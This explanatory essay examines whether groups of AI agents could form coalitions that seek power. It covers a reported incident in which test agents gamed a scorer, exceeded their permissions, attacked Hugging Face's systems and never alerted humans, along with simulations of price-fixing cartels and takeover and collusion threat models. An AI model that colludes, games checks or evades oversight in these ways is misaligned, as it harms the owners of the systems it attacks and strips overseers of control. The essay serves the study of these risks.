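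The agents' behaviour roughly fits this reasoning. One agent proposed a risky way of learning about the scorer, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. When the proposer's own turn came, it decided that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit and removed what it had set up. In one exception, other agents persuaded an agent with a very large budget left to end its run for the group.

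### Why they attacked Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning it found a way to get data out of the company's systems, and other agents soon repeated and extended the attack. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. PHASEONE[big] assigned some of the work but did not lead the attack, and it seemed to lose interest when its helpers found nothing useful for its own plans.

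Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
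| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting their target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the attack itself is weak evidence that the group had a goal of its own, because nearly every agent already wanted to get past the scorer before it joined. An observer who knew this could have predicted most of what the group did.

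The better evidence for a group goal is that later agents continued projects after the agents that began them were gone. The group also tried new approaches when old ones stalled. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is goal-directed behaviour, but the group was still pursuing a goal that most members already had when they joined.

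The agents' interest in equipment and login details fits the idea of instrumental convergence, because agents with different tasks all found the same resources useful, sometimes without a clear plan for using them. They also took control of machines and private data against the owners' wishes, but they didn't try to rule the people at Hugging Face or make them work for the group.

Many agents noted that the attack went beyond what they were allowed to do. One carried on because, in its words, "task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One refused to join, and another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to get access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when an agent objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

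Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. We therefore don't know whether the group would have dissolved, split or found something else to do once its members had passed the test.

### How unusual the conditions were

The impossible tasks mattered a lot because agents that could pass honestly had much less reason to look for allies. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Relative to their number, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others.

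The agents in this group were also similar to one another, and training had already encouraged most of them to cooperate. About 95 percent ran on a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During training in May, agents had begun leaving one another messages through a shared service, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced such improvised cooperation.

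OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it replaced the service on 6 July, and agents built new ones within two days. On 19 July, agents running on yet another model used material that earlier agents had left behind and gained high-level access to some of OpenAI's research systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel therefore counts three AI "civilizations" in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026). The repeated return of the message boards is good evidence that such groups form easily under these conditions, but weaker evidence that they keep growing by their own efforts, because much of the growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July.

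The word "civilization" also suggests more than the record supports. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises readers to examine critically any claim that applies a human concept, such as collective intelligence, to groups of agents. The three groups had rules, a division of labour and some shared history, but no families or economy. Most members had been given the same kind of test.

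The incident also involved no competition. One agent's passing didn't make the others less likely to pass, and no second group was trying to beat the first. A large coalition can evidently form among AI agents that aren't competing with one another, but this case doesn't show whether competition would favour coalitions that seek control.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the analysis. They warn that it made mistakes and may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. Missing data is probably a smaller problem, because they could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had.

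### How alarming the incident is

Cotra, writing for herself and not for METR, finds the incident extremely worrying. The cheating publicly known six months earlier involved single agents editing a test or looking up its answers. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. In August, she wrote that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company gave it more and more work.

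Others find the incident less alarming. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised", since companies increasingly build agents to work together. Some readers doubt that the agents had gone rogue in any deep sense, because talking to one another and deceiving the scorer were just useful ways to complete a task. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from an unusual combination of events. It also reports that agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. But in its public statement, OpenAI also called the incident a warning shot for itself and the world.

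Cotra's view of the agents' ability is well supported. Before July, few people would have expected a thousand isolated agents to find one another, divide up the work and break into a well-defended company within days. Her estimate of how far agents are from a takeover is harder to defend, because a takeover would need agents whose aims last longer than a test, and a passing score would have satisfied the aims of most of the July agents. But OpenAI's training unintentionally strengthened its models' habit of setting up secret message boards, and longer-lasting aims could arise in the same way.

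The agents also made little effort to hide from people, as opposed to the automated scorer. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden from people if that had been their aim. If she is right, the next such group may leave a much poorer record of what it did.

### Price pacts between vending machines

Agents that compete for the same customers behave differently. Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, runs a simulation in which an AI model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The model finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and its score is its final bank balance. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the models knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which ones.

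In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The figure of about $11,182 that also circulates for Opus 5 is its average from five runs with no competitors.

The three models were each paying $1.50 for a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers want 300 bottles and the sellers split the sales equally at $2.15, each earns $65 (100 × $0.65). If the one-cent difference attracts every customer, the seller charging $2.14 earns $192 (300 × $0.64). Human cartels face the same incentive to undercut, and the contest's fixed length strengthens it, as a known last round does in the prisoner's dilemma.

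TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon Labs counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5 across all runs, 2 by Sol and 1 by Kimi. Opus 5 recognized at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Some of the agents that cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to look to the agents' situation before the model's character to explain their behavior. An agent gave up almost nothing by sharing a discovery on the message board, whereas every customer a seller gained in the vending contest was one that another seller lost.

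Different models behave differently in the same contest. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in an earlier round. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that in five later runs, only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. A few runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they show that the tendency to collude varies among AI agents.

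Agents can also keep their pacts. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who could send messages during eight rounds. Agents running on every model in the test agreed on minimum prices and enforced them. The two experiments show that pacts form and sometimes fail, but both have a fixed number of sellers, so they don't show whether successful cartels would grow or look for other ways to gain power.

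### Ten agents in a simulated town

The company Emergence AI built a simulation that gave agents more ways to act politically. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. Agents needed energy to survive. They could vote at the town hall to change the rules, move resources, delete an agent or create a new one, and a proposal needed 70 percent of the vote to pass. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed them.

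The researchers ran five versions of the town. Four each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. The crime counts come from the team, as reported by IFLScience.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate, with real disagreement |
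| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | None |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | The most votes, close to deadlock |

Akkil and colleagues say they did not design the study to rank models, although press accounts presented it as a contest between AI governments. Their paper shows one representative run for each town, but they ran each several times and saw similar patterns. The models were also fairly small or old by late 2026. The safest conclusion is that the same rules can produce a working assembly, a crime wave or no politics at all, depending on which model runs the agents.

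The results from the mixed town are harder to interpret. Crime there rose quickly and then levelled off. According to the team's own account in IFLScience, it levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. The paper suggests that the agents may have developed some restraint, but crime may have levelled off mostly because fewer agents were left to commit it.

Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they committed a few violent ones in the mixed town. This suggests that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, though the mixed town had only a handful of agents of each type. Agreement was also harder to reach there. If each of ten voters independently has a 55 percent chance of supporting a proposal, the proposal reaches 70 percent support only about 27 percent of the time, whereas if each has a 98 percent chance, almost every proposal does.

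None of the towns grew, although their members could vote to create new agents. Members of the Claude and Gemini towns never made a proposal mainly to do this. The mixed town approved one new member and spent days preparing a welcome, but the newcomer never appeared. This is mild evidence against the idea that groups grow whenever they can. However, the towns had no rivals, so their members had little to gain from growth.

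Emergence AI has a commercial interest in these results. Fortune describes it as a start-up that serves businesses, and its paper argues that safety tests should cover whole systems of agents over long periods, as its platform does. The company has released its prompts and data, so others can check its work. In September 2026 it announced another eight simulations, about how leading models handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports the main finding, that agents can easily team up to get around restrictions. The Hugging Face incident makes this believable, but the finding also benefits a company with a platform for studying groups of agents.

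### How many agents can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) studied a much simpler kind of coordination. Each agent holds one of two meaningless opinions. Again and again, one agent sees what all the others have chosen and chooses anew. Agents tend to follow the majority, and a number *β* measures how strongly. If *m* is the majority's share minus the minority's, an agent picks the majority opinion with probability

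½ (1 + tanh(*βm*))

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose that 60 percent hold one opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 1.5, the next agent picks that opinion with a probability of about 65 percent, and the majority tends to grow. If *β* is 0.8, the probability is only about 58 percent, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is a *β* of 1.

Agents were less likely to follow the majority in larger groups, so each model had a group size beyond which its agents could hardly ever agree. More capable models had higher limits, and for the most capable ones the limit was above the usual size of informal human groups. This suggests that more capable models could hold larger coalitions together. But the agents had nothing at stake in the choice. Agreeing on a meaningless label is much easier than agreeing on who gets the customers, as the vending contest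 shows, and a group that agrees on a label hasn't yet done anything together.

### The four steps in each study

| Study | Groups form | Groups keep growing | Groups acquire goals of their own | Goals include control of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Shown | Partly shown: the group grew for days, mostly as OpenAI launched more agents | Unclear: projects outlived their founders, but members already shared the goal | Partly shown: agents seized machines and data but did not try to rule people |
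| Vending contest | Shown, but members often broke their pacts | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown: the pacts aimed at higher prices |
| Auction agents | Shown, and members enforced their pacts | Not tested | Not shown | Not shown: the pacts aimed at higher prices |
| Emergence World (first study) | Shown in some towns but not in others | Not shown: no town added a member | Not tested | Not tested: the towns had no outsiders |
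| De Marzo and colleagues | Partly shown: agents agreed but did not act together | Not tested, though better models could agree in larger groups | Not tested | Not tested |

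## Whether the limits on human coalitions would hold for AI agents

Conquered land helps to pay for further conquests, yet no early empire took over the world. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked why the Egyptians and Sumerians didn't. His answer is that a pharaoh needs a general, who may seize the throne, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Those who do the work have their own aims, and whoever ordered it can't watch them all the time.

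An AI system might avoid the problem of disloyal generals by sending a copy of itself instead and staying in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks that coordination costs are the main limit on the growth of empires, so groups of AI agents could become much larger than any human group. This argument probably gives disloyal generals too much weight, because mountains, outside powers that help the weaker side, and subjects who resist foreign rule have also stopped empires. An army of copies would still face opponents.

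### What AI agents could do that people can't

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level, points out that a copy of an AI system can include its memories as well as its code. A laboratory could probably run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work, whereas training a human researcher takes years.

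A general copied from the ruler starts with the ruler's memories and goals, but he is loyal only if those goals aren't about himself. If the ruler wants Egypt to grow, the copy will want that too, but if the ruler wants to sit on the throne, the copy will compete with him for it. An AI that relies on other kinds of AI would also have the pharaoh's problem of depending on subordinates whose goals may differ from his own. Hendrycks compares such an AI to a government whose departments work against each other. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture urged Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration urged them to eat less saturated fat.

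AI agents could also exchange internal states directly, which Millidge likens to telepathy. People must put their thoughts into words, and large organizations pass those words through many layers of management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee. The hypothetical firm that lost 10 percent of its output at each layer of management could not profitably employ 100,000 workers. If one manager could supervise them all, each worker would produce 90 at a cost of 60, and the firm would make a profit of 3 million.

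Millidge adds that AI systems might read one another's code and thoughts, which could make deception almost impossible. Hendrycks also hopes that AI systems can inspect one another, but warns that an AI that sincerely believed its dangerous plan was harmless would pass an honesty test. Rivals would also have to allow inspection, and each could show a harmless program while running a different one.

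Two AI systems could even merge. Suppose a large system's goal is to make paperclips, a small one's is to make staples, and the large one has 99 percent of the bargaining power. In the online discussion of Millidge's talk, a reader suggested that they could become a single system that gives paperclips 99 percent of the weight and staples 1 percent, and that both might gain. But this has the same problem as adding up Alice's and Bob's wishes for cake. If paperclips and staples take the same resources to make, and each extra one is worth as much as the last, the merged system makes only paperclips. The small system would do better with a guaranteed share of the factories. Another reader pointed out that people already merge their goals a little, with friends or by founding a company, so AI agents may differ from us only in degree.

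### What a group of copies gives up

Genewein and colleagues think that many human-level AI systems could together form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and goals that differ from their members'. Some of these groups might be decentralized, with agents that trade and use prices or auctions to decide who does what. Others might be centralized, with one planner directing agents that could all be copies of it. People rarely manage large-scale central planning because they communicate too slowly.

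According to the report, neither form will probably win everywhere, and the open question is which will arise in which situations. This matters for the third of the four steps because an observer could probably predict the behavior of a centralized group of copies from a single set of goals, whereas a market of AI agents, like a market of people, might have no goal.

Copies' lack of diversity is a weakness, though. Human groups do well partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they specialize, and Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far identical AI systems can benefit from specialization. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, argue that large, diverse groups usually make more intellectual progress than any single brilliant inquirer, and that the same should apply to AI. For example, if each reviewer misses a serious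 flaw one time in ten, three reviewers who make independent mistakes will all miss it one time in a thousand, while three copies with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in ten.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) considers the related worry that AI systems with a single shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. It argues that they could share a goal while using competing strategies and models of the world. That seems right, but it brings back some of the coordination problems that copying was supposed to remove. Generals who all want Egypt to grow can still disagree about whether to attack, and someone has to settle the disagreement.

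### Limits that would remain

Millidge compares the merging of minds to the origin of multicellular life. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, while a liver cell can specialize. Minds that joined closely enough could specialize in the same way and form "super-minds" far larger than any person. The comparison has some support, because the groups of cells that have gone furthest towards becoming individuals are clones, and copies of an AI system resemble clones. But most groups of cells never got that far, and Millidge allows that AI minds might behave more like slime moulds, joining for some purpose and then separating.

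He also expects super-minds to suffer from "mind cancer", in which a member starts to reproduce for its own benefit. Even identical cells need policing, and AI copies would too, because new experiences or a hostile message could change what one of them does. If each copy had a one in a million chance of turning on the group on any given day, a group of a million would have about a 63 percent chance each day that at least one did so. A large group would therefore have to catch disloyal members, however rare they were. Genewein and colleagues also mention "persuasion cascades", in which a bad idea spreads from agent to agent. These might be worse than cancer, because an argument that wins over one copy may well win over the others.

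Distance sets another limit. Nothing travels faster than light, so a mind has to think more slowly as it gets bigger. Millidge imagines a mind that fills a Dyson sphere, a shell of machines around a star. If the shell were as wide as the Earth's orbit, a signal would need more than 16 minutes to cross it. Sending a question to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and getting an answer back would take more than eight years.

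On Earth, however, this limit hardly matters. Light could travel halfway round the planet in about 0.07 seconds, while the East India Company's letters took months. Even to an AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a reply from the other side of the world would seem to take only a little over two minutes.

Copies that can't stay in touch will also drift apart as they learn different things. An AI that sent a probe to a distant galaxy would exchange only a few thoughts with it over billions of years. Millidge concludes that an AI would send out only successors whose goals it could trust to stay the same, so how far its territory could spread would depend on how well it could design them. Copies on Earth could also drift if they did different jobs for long enough. The group could replace a copy that had drifted with a fresh one, but it would lose what the old one had learned.

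The table sorts these limits, along with balancing, by what they depend on. "Organizations" means any group of agents, human or not.

| Limit | A fact about | Would it hold for AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers can't copy themselves | Humans | No, but copying ensures loyalty only if the goals aren't about oneself |
| Orders and reports lose information on the way | Mostly humans | Much less |
| Allies can hide their intentions | Mostly humans | Perhaps less, if AI systems learn to read one another |
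| Members want different things | Organizations | Yes, though less among copies |
| Members gain by turning on the group | Organizations | Yes |
| Similar members make the same mistakes | Organizations | Yes, especially among copies |
| Separated members drift apart | Organizations, and physics over long distances | Yes |
| Weaker parties join forces against the strongest | Organizations | Yes, until one party outweighs the rest |
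| Signals take time | Physics | Yes, but it hardly matters on Earth |

### How long a balance among AI systems would last

If joining a super-mind is better than staying outside it, minds may keep joining until only one is left. Millidge thinks this could well happen. He doesn't expect such a singleton ever to break up, so he thinks the chance that one exists should rise over time. But he expects a singleton that grew this way to have broader values than one that began as a single AI and seized power, because each new member has to like what it is joining. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs live and work together and so produced large, successful societies. The comparison works only if minds are free to refuse, since a city that pays tribute to an empire to avoid being destroyed has little influence on the empire's values.

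Millidge's conditions for cooperation among AI systems include gains from trade, ways to detect cheating, a memory of past dealings and good communication. AI agents might meet all of these better than people do. He also thinks agents need limits on how much they can calculate. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. An agent that could work out every case might still cooperate, but it wouldn't need values like "don't steal".

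Above all, the agents must have roughly equal power. Millidge stresses that being the most powerful agent is very different from being more powerful than all the others combined. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, for instance, agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 stay together.

Copying could upset such a balance. An AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself, which then seek more chips. In the discussion of Millidge's talk, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "zombie dynamics", because zombies make more zombies. If only the agent with a power of 5 doubled, it would have 10 against the others' combined 7 and would not need either as an ally. If all three doubled, they would have 6, 8 and 10, and the balance would hold. The danger therefore comes from one agent getting chips faster than its rivals. A shared limit on the supply of chips could slow the leader down, or it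 could let the leader corner the supply.

Byrnes also distinguishes caring about friendship for its own sake from being friendly because it is useful. As a child he asked his parents to drive him places, and he dropped the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI that cooperated only because cooperation was useful would drop its allies just as easily. This is a strong objection to the hope that competition will give AI systems kind values, but a weaker one to the prediction that they will cooperate, because a purely strategic agent has good reasons to keep its promises while others can punish it.

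Millidge agrees that competition doesn't always produce good values, and that cooperation among AI systems needn't involve people. One reader responded that corporations can make agreements and have reputations to protect, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another noted that humans learned to cooperate with humans of similar power, while their treatment of other animals is "not encouraging". *Cooperation with and between AGIs* is slightly more hopeful. It suggests that AI systems will take some time to settle on a shared goal, and that people may have enough bargaining power in the meantime to get some of their own values included, though it describes this as hard to analyse.

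### An AI Leviathan

Hendrycks wants to use the balance of power while it exists. His "AI Leviathan", named after the state in Thomas Hobbes's philosophy, is a coalition of AI systems that would stop any one of them from seizing control, much as Boehm's foragers stop a bully. He wants developers to build the technical means for this cooperation early, to avoid repeating the mistake of the internet's designers, who gave little thought to security. Decades of patches have not made up for it.

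The coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks notes that power is often very unequal, citing eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of humanity. Weapons reduce such differences among people, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. It might be hard to find anything that works as well against an AI with few weak points.

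Hendrycks also worries that the coalition could succeed and then turn on people. He calls this outcome catastrophic, but still finds it plausible that a group of AI systems with different goals would be less dangerous than one very powerful system. To reduce the risk, he wants the Leviathan to depend on humans, as algae depend on coral for shelter while giving it up to 90 percent of the organic material they make. Designers might build AI systems that can't work properly unless people are doing well. But AI systems without this dependence would be more efficient, so Hendrycks expects AI systems to evolve ways around it eventually.

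A forager band that restrains a bully includes nearly everyone he could have bullied, so it has little reason to oppress them afterwards. The worry about an AI Leviathan is serious because humans could end up outside it, like a neighbouring band, and equality within the coalition would not protect them.

### Making collusion difficult

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion fails. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints the argument, collusion is easier when there are few agents, when they are similar, communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly, and when the plot can succeed without everyone. People should therefore use many different systems, restrict communication between them, give them separate decisions instead of a long series, and make sure that a single honest system can spoil a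 plot. For instance, some AI systems could propose plans, others could look for faults in them, and humans could make the choice.

Suppose ten reviewers check a harmful plan, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, all ten will keep quiet only about 11 percent of the time. Drexler adds that developers have practical reasons to work this way anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics give better answers.

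Critics reply that if twenty systems much smarter than us could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that we hadn't thought of. Giving them conflicting goals might not be enough to prevent this. If two AI systems have incompatible goals and each gets nothing while people stay in charge, both would prefer to take over together and toss a coin for the result, since half a chance is better than none. The coin toss would be worth nothing to them only if each system hated the other's success as much as it valued its own. Drexler's argument shows that some arrangements can make collusion hard, but not that developers will choose those arrangements.

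The evidence so far is mixed. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but some agents objected, tried to warn the organizers and finally staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the simulation thought the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, researchers found no agent that alerted a human, and the agents got around the isolation meant to keep them apart.

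King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a test of a similar idea, that AI systems with different values can keep one another from extremes. The researchers told some systems to prioritize human welfare, others to prioritize the environment and others to have no particular values, then tried to provoke them into extreme positions. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this also made them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. Assigning roles to models is a limited test of Drexler's proposal, because they may still have a lot in common.

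Copies of one model are the hardest case for Drexler. If the ten reviewers are copies that see the same evidence and make the same choice, the chance that all of them keep quiet rises from 11 percent to 80 percent. Copies may not need to communicate to cooperate. In the game between the two valleys, two copies that are sure to choose alike will either both help and get 3 each or both stay home and get 1 each. If they reason this way, they will help each other even in a game they play only once. An agent that treats its copy's choice as unconnected to its own will still stay home, but nobody yet knows how to make sure that an AI treats the choices as unconnected.

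People who oversee AI systems can still take precautions. They can count any number of copies as a single witness, and they can keep copies from sharing new information or a common clock, which makes a joint action harder to time. They can also run the same copy many times from a saved state, changing the circumstances slightly, to see when it lies. Having a different model do the checking is better. But a few companies' general-purpose models now do much of the work that Drexler expected many specialized systems to share. Those models learned from much of the same text, so even models from rival companies may not be fully independent reviewers.
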